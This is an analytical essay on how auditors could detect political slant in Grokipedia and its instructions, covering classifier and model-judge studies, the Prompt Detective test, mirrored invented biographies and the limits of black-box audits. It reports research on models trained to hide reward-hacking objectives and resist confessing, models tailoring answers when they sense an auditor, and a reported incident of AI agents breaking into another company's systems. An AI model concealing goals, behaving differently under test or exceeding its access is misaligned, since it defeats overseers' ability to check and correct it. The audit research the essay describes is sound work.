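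Automated methods can cover more text. Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, compared the two encyclopedias' articles on abortion, cannabis legalisation, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. They scored each sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right), using a classifier that other researchers had trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles to tell left-leaning text from right-leaning text. Most of the articles in both encyclopedias scored left of the middle, but Grokipedia's were further right on all six topics, averaging about 0.6 on cannabis and gun control.

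They also measured how close to the top left-leaning and right-leaning sentences appear within the first 18% of each article, since people typically read only about 18% of the words on a web page. The two encyclopedias placed left-leaning sentences similarly, with an average gap of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. For right-leaning sentences the gap was 0.28, and Grokipedia generally placed them higher. Counting facts or phrases over the whole article would miss this change in emphasis, which is the same kind as in the minimum-wage example.

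Eibl and colleagues print example sentences that show what the classifier responds to. It marked as left-leaning a Grokipedia sentence that gives the number of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School, and as right-leaning a sentence reporting that the Czech Republic had written armed self-defence into its charter of rights. Both sentences state facts without taking a side. The classifier has presumably learned which facts left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers tend to print.

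This makes the finding that both encyclopedias lean left almost worthless, since an article's subject can shift its score left or right however it is worded. The difference between two articles on the same subject is more informative, because choosing which facts to include is one way to slant a text, but six pairs are very few. Koch and Posztos's classifier placed nine in ten Republican biographies further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only about half of Democratic ones. They likewise caution that it can't distinguish taking sides from describing positions.

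### Using models as judges

A language model can read a whole article and follow an instruction to ignore the subject's own opinions, which a sentence classifier can't do. In their study of politicians, Vlahos and colleagues used Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 as judges. Each model read one article at a time and scored it from −2 to +2, with negative scores for bias against the politician. The models reported some bias in 39% of their ratings of Grokipedia articles and 30% of their ratings of Wikipedia articles.

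The politician's party mattered much more on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. The rating of a Grokipedia article rose by 0.22 points for each standard deviation the party stood further right on economics, with the other eight scales held constant. Support for LGBT equality lowered the rating by about 0.1 point on Grokipedia but raised it slightly on Wikipedia. These effects are averages over thousands of ratings and are modest on a scale four points wide. Grokipedia's articles were also more favorable to politicians whose parties were committed to free elections and democratic norms, and slightly less favorable to those whose parties avoided populist rhetoric, so the results don't follow a simple party line.

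The judges are themselves models with political leanings, so Vlahos and colleagues took several precautions. They chose models from American, Chinese and European companies whose politics differ in earlier tests. When they analysed each encyclopedia separately, they allowed for the fact that some judges are more generous than others. They also subtracted each judge's rating of the Grokipedia article from its rating of the Wikipedia article on the same politician. Suppose that a judge adds an amount *f* to every article about a politician it favours. If the articles deserve the ratings *w* and *g*, the difference is

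(w + f) − (g + f) = w − g

and the favouritism disappears.

That works only if *f* is the same for both articles. A judge might detect praise of a conservative more readily than the same praise of a liberal. It would then detect most of Grokipedia's favouritism toward the right but miss some of Wikipedia's favouritism toward the left, and subtraction wouldn't remove the error. This is a real possibility because most language models lean left.

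Grok's ratings are the best evidence that the measured bias doesn't come from the judges, because Grok wrote one of the two encyclopedias and earlier tests disagree about whether it leans left or right. Grok also rated Grokipedia as more biased, though by a small margin. The average size of the bias it found was 0.42 points on Grokipedia and 0.38 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.95 and 0.71 for Claude. Vlahos and colleagues conclude that the patterns are in the articles and don't come from the judges. Grok's ratings support that conclusion but don't prove it, since the four models were probably trained on much of the same text and could make the same mistakes.

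The judges also differed widely in how readily they reported bias. DeepSeek rated 87% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. All four gave the same score to 24% of the articles. Their scores were within one point of each other 88% of the time, but that figure overstates their agreement, because a judge that nearly always gives a 0 will rarely be far from the others. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

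Nobody has yet compared these ratings with human ones. A check like the one in *Epistemic Substitution* would cost little. People from both political sides could rate a few hundred of the same articles without knowing which encyclopedia each came from. An auditor could also give the judges mirrored test articles and see whether the ratings differed.

### What the comparisons establish about the text

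Each of these measures has a different serious weakness. Outlet ratings ignore wording, the sentence classifiers ignore citations, and the model judges read the whole article but may be politically biased themselves. All of them place Grokipedia to the right of Wikipedia on average. Such different errors are unlikely to produce the same result by coincidence, so the relative slant is about as well established as anything about Grokipedia. The slant is concentrated in the articles that Grok rewrote, varies a good deal from one article to the next, and is smaller than the most quoted examples suggest.

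It also seems to have outlasted a large revision of the site. Mohammadi and Yasseri collected their articles in November 2025, when Grokipedia was new. Vlahos and colleagues collected theirs in March 2026 from version 0.2, in which the average politician's article had shrunk from about 15,500 words to 6,500. *Epistemic Substitution* followed 69 other articles from November 2025 to September 2026 and found that the typical length had barely changed, though the article on Islam had grown from 20,688 words to 34,458. Because articles can change this much, an auditor describing Grokipedia today has to download it again.

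A slant in the published text doesn't by itself show what caused it. Because the rightward shift was strongest in contested subjects, Yasseri and Mohammadi suggested in the earlier version of their study that it might be a systematic decision by Grokipedia's creators. They added that they couldn't check this without the prompts, and the journal version doesn't repeat the suggestion. A model's training, or the websites its search can reach, might also affect contested subjects most.

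Even a very regular pattern in the articles doesn't show what caused it. Grokipedia's articles contain about 21 citations per 1,000 words, and the figure varies so little between subjects and lengths that *Epistemic Substitution* compares it to a mechanical quota. Somebody at xAI may have written such a quota into the prompt, or Grok may equally have learned to cite at this rate in training. The published articles would look the same in either case.

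## The case that controlled test articles can expose an instruction

Every comparison so far has relied on articles that xAI chose to publish. Each article gives an auditor only one output, and the auditor can only guess which text and search results Grok was working from. If auditors supplied the article themselves, they would know the exact input, could have the model rewrite it fifty times, and could change one word to see how the rewrites changed.

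*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) proposes that outsiders use such experiments to catch a company steering its model toward an ideology. Its statistics come from Prompt Detective, a test that Levin and colleagues published in 2025 for companies that suspect a rival of using their system prompt. A company can't read the rival's prompt, but it can put the same questions to both services and compare the answers.

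### How Prompt Detective works

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two batches of answers will differ even when the same prompt produced both. Prompt Detective is a way of finding out whether they differ by more than that. An auditor who suspected that a company had changed its editorial rules would use it like this:

1. Prepare *n* test articles.
2. Have the model rewrite each article *k* times before the suspected change and *k* times after it.
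3. Convert every rewrite into an embedding.
4. Average the embeddings on each side, and calculate the similarity of the two averages with the formula given earlier for comparing passages.
5. For each test article, mix its 2*k* rewrites together, deal them at random into two new groups of *k*, and calculate the similarity again.
6. Repeat the shuffle many times, and count how often it gives a similarity as low as the real one or lower. That share is the *p*-value. If it is below a threshold, usually 0.05, conclude that the prompts differ.

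The shuffling (a permutation test) is necessary because a similarity score means little by itself. Suppose the two averages are (4, 3) and (3, 4), so their similarity is 0.96. If nearly all the shuffles give 0.99 or more, 0.96 is surprisingly low and something has probably changed. If half of them give less than 0.96, the model varies that much from one attempt to the next.

The auditor shuffles rewrites only within each article because texts on different subjects have different embeddings whatever the prompt. If the auditor also shuffled rewrites between an article on abortion and one on tariffs, some groups would contain more rewrites about abortion than others, and the similarity would fall for a reason unrelated to the prompt.

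A very small test can't get *p* below 0.05, however large the change. With one test article and three rewrites per side, there are 20 ways to split the six rewrites into two groups of three. The real split and the same split with the groups swapped have exactly the same similarity, so the smallest possible *p* is 2/20, or 0.10.

A second article solves the problem. Each of the first article's 20 splits can be paired with each of the second's 20, which makes 400 combinations and lowers the smallest possible *p* to 2/400, or 0.005. The numerator is still 2 because swapping the groups for only one article would put its old rewrites together with the other article's new ones. With *n* articles that each have *S* splits, the smallest possible *p* is 2/*S*ⁿ.

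How close a real test comes to that minimum depends on how much the prompt affects the output. For *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026), Chen, Gao and colleagues collected 288,000 responses from four models under different system prompts. The choice of prompt accounted for 24.4% of the variation in the responses on average. It accounted for 42.9% on mathematics problems, where a model can set out its working in many ways, but only 1.7% on general-knowledge questions, most of which have a standard answer. An auditor should therefore pick subjects that a competent writer could treat in several ways, since an article on the boiling point of water would be much the same under any rule. In their experiments, 25 questions with three answers each were enough for reliable detection.

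### Can it detect an ideological instruction?

Kröger and Barkett tried the test on three kinds of changes to a system prompt. In each comparison, they asked a model the same five questions under two prompts and checked whether the test could tell the two sets of answers apart. In 23% to 38% of the comparisons, depending on the experiment, the two prompts were identical, so any difference the test reported would be a false positive.

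The religious experiment used a bland prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", plus a sentence giving the model one of 20 outlooks, from Catholic to Satanist to atheist. The conspiracy experiment was meant to be harder. The added text gave the model sympathy for a controversial political claim, such as that Barack Obama was born outside the United States, and told it to let this influence its answers without mentioning it. The questions were about subjects like economic inequality and what schools should emphasise, and never about the claim itself.

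For the last experiment, they used the real system prompt of the Grok 4 chatbot, which xAI had published. They wrote a conservative Christian version by hand, adding one instruction and altering four others. For example, the original told Grok to search for sources representing all parties to a controversy, and the new version told it to prioritize sources that agreed with conservative principles.

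| Experiment | Model | Changes detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.95 |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.95 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.98 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 1.00 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 0.99 |
| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 0.98 |
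| Real prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 1.00 |

These are very good results, and the conspiracy experiment is the most encouraging for an auditor. It suggests that an auditor doesn't always have to guess what an instruction is about, because an outlook can affect answers on other subjects. (A narrow rule about a few articles would be much harder to find this way.)

Grok 4's perfect score consists of 37 detections of the same hand-written change, so it shows that the test works consistently on that change but provides little evidence about whether it would detect others. The change was also unsubtle, since it told the model to judge sources against "biblical values", an instruction that a company trying to be discreet would be unlikely to give.

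Kröger and Barkett compared prompts that had an added ideology with prompts that had nothing added, but they never tested a harmless addition, such as "You are a keen gardener." The test might well have detected that too, in which case its high accuracy shows that it can detect additions to a prompt, but not that it can recognise ideological ones.

### A change is not a slant

Kröger and Barkett admit that the test is oversensitive. They cite Levin and colleagues' finding that even typos in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. A typo is unlikely to alter a model's position on abortion, so a positive result shows only that something has changed.

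Companies often change their models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 commercial model services over more than four months that found 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked two of the companies about them, both declined to give details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, compressing the model to make it cheaper to run, and editing the system prompt among the possible causes, but detecting a change doesn't show which of them was responsible.

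Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tested weekly for a year at a threshold of 0.05 would have a 93% chance of at least one, even if the company had changed nothing. Statisticians have ways to correct for this. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), for example, uses a method that accumulates evidence from one check to the next, so the auditor can look at the results at any time.

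The test also can't show whether the second set of answers has moved left or right, because its similarity to the first set would be the same either way. *The New York Times* found a case where this matters when it tested the Grok chatbot in 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the prompt from May, but named the left under a July prompt with an instruction to be "politically incorrect".

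FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues. Prompt Detective would count both shifts as change without distinguishing their direction. The reporters could tell them apart because they scored each answer politically, as Kröger and Barkett suggest doing after an alarm.

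Embeddings respond to style as well as content, so they can hide a change or exaggerate it. Chen and colleagues tried to recognise copied prompts, and measured success on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On one set of short answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone reduced their score from 0.978 to 0.547.

Prompt Detective's most serious limit for studying Grokipedia is that it needs something to compare with, either answers from before the change or a known reference prompt. If xAI gave Grok a political rule before the site opened, Grok has written every article under that rule, and there are no earlier articles to compare. The test would find no change even though the articles were slanted.

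### Comparing left with right

An auditor can find a slant that has been there from the start by comparing how the model treats the left and the right in its rewrites. Both sets of rewrites can be produced at the same time, and the auditor doesn't need a copy of the prompt.

AI companies and researchers already test chatbots in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposing political positions. A model judges whether the two responses are equally helpful and well argued. Grok 4 was even-handed 96% of the time by this measure, slightly more than Anthropic's own models.

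Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models the same request about counterparts such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. They compared the two responses using a list of 38 slanting techniques, which include adding caveats to only one side and demanding more evidence from it. They argue that each technique can be defensible in a single response, so the bias shows only when many responses are considered together. Among the commercial models, Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest on their scale for consistent rhetoric, at 47.4%, and Grok 4.3 scored lowest, at 25.2%, so an audit of one version of Grok is evidently a poor guide to another.

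Neither method fully controls the input. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so an honest writer would describe them differently. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Polistemics*, a study of how models explain parties' positions to voters. They prepared short passages from material for the 2025 German and Dutch elections and replaced each party's name with a placeholder, so they could give a model the same passage with either the real name or a label like "Party A".

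With the real names, all three models that Peters and colleagues tested toned down some parties' language more than others'. The far-right AfD was the most affected in the German material, and its results improved most when the name was removed. A name alone can therefore affect how a model rewrites a political text. The models had been given no political instruction, so unequal treatment can also come from the model itself. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) likewise found that models given equal numbers of left-, centre- and right-leaning news articles wrote politically unbalanced summaries. Further tests are needed to distinguish a model's existing bias from the effect of an instruction.

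### A pair of mirrored test articles

The following is a proposed design for testing an encyclopedia's rewriting system. Nobody has run it on Grokipedia, and the article, the rewrites and the scores are all invented. The auditor writes a short biography:

> Marna Tolliver is a Democratic member of the Corwin County council, which she joined in 2014. In 2017 she led the rebuilding of the Tarn Street bridge, which opened a year late and $2 million over budget. State auditors found in 2019 that her office had paid $8,000 to a printing firm that her brother owned. Tolliver repaid the money and said she had not known who owned the firm. She won re-election in 2020 with 54% of the vote.

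The mirrored article is identical except that "Democratic" becomes "Republican". The biography contains both good and bad facts, which the model can play up or down in either version. It leaves out subjects like taxes and abortion, where the same vote would be normal for one party and surprising for the other.

Tolliver has to be fictional because models add information from their training. When Peters and colleagues removed the passage about a party's position, two of the three models often flagged the information as missing but answered anyway. Most of those answers matched the party's real position. A model rewriting a real senator's biography could also add facts from its training, and the two sides would no longer be comparable. An invented councillor has no reputation except her party's, and the effect of the party is what the auditor wants to test.

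Suppose that the system returns this for the Democratic version:

> Marna Tolliver is a Democratic member of the Corwin County council, which she joined in 2014. In 2017 she led the rebuilding of the Tarn Street bridge, which opened a year late and $2 million over budget, angering local taxpayers. State auditors found in 2019 that her office had funnelled $8,000 to a printing firm that her brother owned. Tolliver repaid the money. She won re-election in 2020 with 54% of the vote.

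And this for the Republican one:

> Marna Tolliver is a Republican member of the Corwin County council, which she joined in 2014. In 2017 she led the rebuilding of the Tarn Street bridge, which opened a year late and $2 million over budget after a spring flood. State auditors found in 2019 that her office had paid $8,000 to a printing firm that her brother owned. Tolliver promptly repaid the money and said she had not known who owned the firm. She won re-election in 2020 with 54% of the vote.

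The auditor lists every change, and scores it +1 if it makes Tolliver look better and −1 if it makes her look worse.

| | Democratic version | Republican version |
|---|---|---|
| Added | "angering local taxpayers" (−1) | "after a spring flood" (+1); "promptly" (+1) |
| Removed | her statement that she had not known who owned the firm (−1) | nothing |
| Reworded | "paid" became "funnelled" (−1) | nothing |
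| Total | −3 | +2 |

The flood is certainly a fabrication, because the bridge doesn't exist. In an article about a real bridge, somebody would have to check.

Two rewrites could differ this much by chance, so the auditor submits each version three times. Suppose the Democratic rewrites score −3, −1 and −2, and the Republican ones +2, 0 and +1. The averages are −2 and +1, a gap of 3 points. Of the 20 ways to split the six scores into two labeled groups of three, only the actual split and the same split with the labels swapped give a gap that large. The *p*-value is therefore 0.10, which isn't strong enough evidence of a real difference. If the scores for a second pair of articles, perhaps about a school principal, also don't overlap and differ in the same direction, the combined *p*-value falls to 0.005.

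Unlike a similarity, the gap has a sign, so it shows the auditor that the system treats the Republican more favorably, not just differently. An auditor who had predicted that direction in advance could count only the real split and not its swap, which would halve the *p*-values.

A third version that names no party would help show which party the system treats differently. If its rewrites also averaged −2, the system would seem to be treating Democrats like anyone else and favouring Republicans. If they averaged +1, it would seem to be treating Democrats more harshly than anyone else. The comparison is imperfect because the model might infer a party from other details.

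The auditor should blank out the party's name before scoring so that the people or models doing it don't know which version they are reading. Scorers will still disagree about some changes. Anthropic reports that human graders agreed on 85% of cases in a similar exercise and that two models from different companies agreed on 92%. A simple count of changes also gives the word "promptly" the same weight as an invented flood. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own scoring, where a minor unsupported detail can count as much as a made-up central argument.

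### From a slant to the rule behind it

An auditor who finds a gap can then investigate what triggers it by changing one detail at a time in the test articles. This is the strongest argument for using them, since published articles rarely differ in only one respect.

Take the invented rule from the beginning of this reference, "Do not call a politician far-right unless the politician accepts the label." The auditor could write four versions of a biography. In two of them newspapers call the politician far-right, and in the other two far-left. In one of each, the politician accepts the label, and in the other rejects it. The system rewrites each version 20 times, and the auditor counts how many rewrites drop the label. A system that followed the rule might produce these invented results:

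| Label in the test article | Politician rejects it | Politician accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| "Far-right" | dropped in 19 of 20 | dropped in 1 of 20 |
| "Far-left" | dropped in 2 of 20 | dropped in 1 of 20 |

The auditor could use this table to work out nearly everything the rule does, but not its exact wording. Many different sentences could have the same effect, and the model might have learned the behaviour in training instead.

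The auditor also has to think of the right detail to vary. Someone who tested the two labels without recording whether the politician accepted them would find that the system dropped "far-right" half the time, which would look like a vague preference instead of a precise rule. Test articles are therefore best for checking suspicions, and the published articles are a good source of them.

### When the model recognises a test

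A model might behave differently if it can tell somebody is testing it. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political survey questions. When nobody said who was asking, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the most partisan questions. When the questions came with the words "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to between 14% and 43%.

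Törnberg and Schimmel also had the models describe who was likely asking when the question gave no clue. 94% of the responses described a researcher, a pollster or an academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. They conclude that an audit partly measures how a model adapts its answers to a presumed auditor. Grok wasn't among the six models, and rewriting an article is a different task from answering a survey. Still, a test article should look like an ordinary source article and reach the model by the same route, preferably mixed in with real ones.

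That is hard to combine with fictional people. Grokipedia's system searches the web, and a search for Marna Tolliver would find nothing. The model might then refuse to write the article or treat the request as a test. The auditor could turn off the search and supply a fixed set of invented sources, but would then miss any rule about which websites to trust. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI's report on its political tests of ChatGPT, similarly leaves out web search because separate systems retrieve and select the sources.

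A partial solution is to run two separate tests. One would use fictional biographies with fixed sources to test the wording. The other would use real subjects with search turned on to test the choice of sources, though with weaker controls.

### Why Grokipedia's published articles are not enough

Running the permutation test on matched pairs of articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia would only confirm that the two encyclopedias differ, which nobody disputes. An auditor would have enough pairs for the test, since Grokipedia has millions of articles and ten pairs would be enough for a small *p*. With one version on each side, there are two ways to split each pair, so ten pairs give 1,024 splits and a smallest possible *p* of about 0.002.

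Published articles lack the controls that make a mirrored test informative. Grokipedia has an article on Pramila Jayapal, but none on a Republican with the same career. It shows one version of each article at a time, so an auditor can't tell how much a second version written under the same rules would differ. An auditor can often identify the Wikipedia page behind an article, but not the search results that Grok read.

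Comparing copies of the site from different dates is possible but not very useful. DiResta and Robertson report that xAI seems to have rewritten the encyclopedia on a massive scale on 14 March 2026. Prompt Detective would no doubt detect a change between copies from before and after that date, but it couldn't distinguish a new political rule from a new model, a new length limit or five months of news.

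The site's forms don't solve the problem either. *How to submit an article to Grokipedia*, a guide by the marketing company BlitzMetrics, describes a form where users propose a topic and Grok either drafts an article or rejects the proposal. The user chooses the topic but not the source text, and gets at most one article. Using the form for mirrored biographies would also be irresponsible, because if Grok accepted them, a public encyclopedia would contain people who don't exist, and chatbots might repeat their invented scandals. DiResta and Robertson cite a count of roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers.

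The Grok chatbot is easier to test than Grokipedia because xAI has published the chatbot's system prompts. Willison (2025) describes a July 2025 update that told Grok to base its responses on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of earlier versions. An auditor can run the chatbot with and without a line like that. The results may not apply to Grokipedia, though, because its instructions are probably different.

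xAI could allow a proper test without revealing its instructions. It would have to accept test articles privately, process them exactly as it processes real ones, and return the rewrites without publishing them. Twenty-five mirrored pairs with three rewrites per side would come to 150 rewrites, a trivial amount of work for a system that has produced more than six million articles.

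## The case that only disclosure or inside access can settle the matter

If xAI agreed to such a test and the rewrites consistently favoured Republicans, outsiders would know that the system treats the parties differently, but not whether anyone had instructed it to. Advocates of disclosure say that no number of outside tests can show whether anyone did.

### One text, several causes

Take an invented finding: an encyclopedia's articles rarely call a politician "far-right", even where Wikipedia's do. At least five arrangements could produce it.

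- The system prompt forbids the label unless the politician accepts it.
- The prompt has no rule about labels, but the search tool skips the newspapers that use this one.
- During training, the developer gave higher scores to drafts without the label, and the model now leaves it out by habit.
- A separate checking pass deletes any description that some source disputes.
- Employees removed the label from prominent articles by hand, and the model copied their style elsewhere.

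The published articles could look the same in all five cases, though a critic would judge a political rule in the prompt much more harshly than a habit that nobody intended. The reason that more articles don't help is easy to write down. Let A and B be two of these explanations and T the published text. Then

P(A | T) / P(B | T) = P(A) / P(B) × P(T | A) / P(T | B)

The last fraction compares how likely the text is under each explanation. If the text is equally likely under both, the fraction is 1, and reading the encyclopedia leaves the odds unchanged. Downloading another million articles doesn't change the odds either if those articles are also equally likely under A and B.

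Test articles can rule out some explanations. If the auditor supplies the sources and the label still disappears, the search tool can't be the whole cause. But test articles can't distinguish a prompt rule from a trained habit or a checking pass. They also can't recover a rule's exact wording, which is sometimes the only evidence of a political motive. "Omit contested labels" and "Omit labels that the left uses unfairly" might produce nearly identical articles, though only the second rule reveals such a motive.

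### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the general argument early. It compares black-box access with two fuller kinds. White-box access covers the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Grokipedia's prompts and logs would mostly belong in this category.

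Several of their objections apply directly to an encyclopedia. An auditor with a finite number of queries can find examples of a fault but can't show that no others exist. The auditor also can't study the parts of a system separately, for instance by testing a filter apart from the model behind it, which matters because the five explanations above differ mainly in which part is responsible. A developer who knows the tests can change the system's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

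Asking the model about its instructions doesn't solve this problem. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match how they reached them. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, by Willison, relays an example from July 2025. A user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its prompt and got a message saying that it couldn't show it. The user then asked whether the prompt explicitly said not to reveal it, and Grok replied "Yes." Willison later added that a display bug might have been the cause, in which case Grok had confirmed an instruction that didn't exist.

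An auditor who has documents can trace a fault to a decision that somebody made, which is the paper's most relevant point for Grokipedia. Much of the paper's evidence for white-box access is about finding inputs that make a model fail. That is useful for safety testing but does little to explain why an article leans right.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper, defends black-box testing as the necessary minimum, arguing that its results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice. Documents offer no such guarantee, since a model can ignore its prompt, as Grok partly did with the apparent rule against citing Wikipedia. An auditor who had only xAI's prompt therefore wouldn't know what readers got.

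### Experiments that compare levels of access

To test the value of access, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then had four teams investigate. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, those teams succeeded because they had access to the weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model.

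One team's failure is weak evidence, and the successful teams had both the training data and the model's weights. Training data can contain plain descriptions of what a developer wants a model to learn, so those teams may have succeeded partly by reading documents rather than by examining weights.

In a more controlled comparison, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see. How much access helped depended heavily on the question the auditor had to answer.

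When the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor network was reasonably large. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the outputs, so it can be estimated from them without seeing inside the model. Measuring whether an encyclopedia treats Democrats and Republicans alike is a similar problem.

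Another task was to catch an operator who secretly returned the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the auditor ranked a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. The score rose by 0.08 when the auditor could see the number behind the prediction, and by roughly another 0.11 as it gained access to the model's internal layers.

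An operator could deceive an encyclopedia's auditors in much the same way, by using a more neutral prompt for their test articles than for real ones. But Goyal and colleagues audited tiny models with five inputs, and chose the false responses to look plausible. An article of several thousand words contains far more information than a yes or a no, so an encyclopedia's auditors might do better than chance.

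*AuditBench* is the best evidence that inside access is not always more effective than outside testing. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with a tool that used a second model to write many varied texts for the target to continue.

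Tools for examining the models' internals did worse than that. On the group of models where they helped most, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained most thoroughly not to confess, they slightly lowered it. The investigator often failed to use its tools' results, so a more capable investigator might benefit more from them.

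Good questions can therefore be worth more than access to weights, but outsiders may still need Grokipedia's documents. The investigators could write the target's system prompt and feed the target raw text, which outsiders can't do with Grokipedia. Sheshadri and colleagues also didn't test what the investigators would have learned from internal records. They had trained the behaviours into the models, and the system prompt gave only a fictional name and developer, so an auditor who read it would have learned nothing about the preference for Russia.

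### What an inside auditor would need

For an encyclopedia written by a model, most of the useful evidence would be ordinary business records.

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, with the dates of its use | Whether an editorial rule existed when the model wrote an article, and its exact words |
| Lists of barred and preferred websites, and the pages that each search returned | Whether the model rejected a source or never saw it |
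| The model version behind each article, and the scoring instructions from its training | Whether a slant arrived with a new model, and whether the developer had rewarded it |
| Drafts, and the output of each checking pass | The step at which the wording changed |
| The original decision on each suggested edit, with the model's reasons | Whether the model held suggestions from left and right to the same standard |
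| A log of human interventions | Whether an employee changed an article or ordered a rewrite |
| Internal tests for bias, and what staff wrote about them | Whether the company knew about a slant, and whether it wanted one |

The dates are essential because xAI may have replaced the prompt several times, and the current prompt can't explain an article Grok wrote under an earlier one. With the first three records, an auditor could also delete one line from a prompt, regenerate the article with the same model and sources, and see whether the slant went away.

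The decision records have to be the originals. DiResta and Robertson found that many edits Grokipedia had once listed as accepted later appeared as rejected. The mass rewrite of March 2026 had apparently removed the passages the suggestions were attached to. Some of the changes were still in the articles, so anyone who relied on the current log would count edits that Grok had made as refusals.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation about training and deployment, and that developers decide what access evaluators get. The usual reason for refusing access is the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues answer that financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality agreements, and that AI auditors could work on the company's premises. An auditor could then report whether Grokipedia's prompts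 contain a rule that favours a party, without publishing the prompts.

Such a report would be only as reliable as the terms of the inspection allowed. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Under the same terms, xAI could let auditors read an editorial rule and then remove it from their report.

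### Whether publishing the prompts would be enough

A simpler answer is for xAI to post its prompts online. They are only text, and the company already publishes some of its prompts for the Grok chatbot.

In May 2025, Grok briefly answered unrelated questions on X with remarks about the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. In reply to reporters from *The Guardian*, it wrote that its creators had instructed it to treat the subject as real. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) records that the company responded by publishing its Grok prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and promising to keep them up to date. However, xAI doesn't appear to have released the altered prompt, so the public could read its replacements but had only Grok's own account of the instruction.

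In July 2025, a new version of the published prompt included instructions for Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and added that there was "No need to repeat this to the user." Because the text was public, users could connect it with the answers they were getting. Without it, they would have had only a suspicion about those answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported their complaints on 8 July in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*.

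Then Grok started posting antisemitic remarks. Willison guessed that the cause was that line about the media, along with another telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Two days later, a statement from Grok's account attributed the posts to different lines, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Those words weren't in the published history. If the statement was right, Willison had read the public prompts carefully but blamed the wrong lines because the ones responsible were missing. He noted that xAI was updating the files by hand and urged it to automate the process.

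Even a complete prompt might not have explained the episode. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the prompt, since a small prompt change can't make other companies' models racist. On that view, Grok's training had made it unusually susceptible to such changes.

xAI does not appear to have published a prompt for Grokipedia. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed nine public repositories, none of them for the encyclopedia. The description of the prompt repository mentions only the chat assistant and the bot on X. xAI had last updated that repository on 18 November 2025 and had released at least four new versions of Grok since then.

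### Checking a published prompt against the articles

If xAI published Grokipedia's prompt, outsiders would want to know whether Grok had used it. Prompt Detective works best with several responses to each request, but Grokipedia publishes only one version of each article. The following proposal, which nobody has tried, allows for that.

1. The auditor picks 30 newly written articles at random. For each, xAI supplies the prompt, the model version and the saved pages that the search returned.
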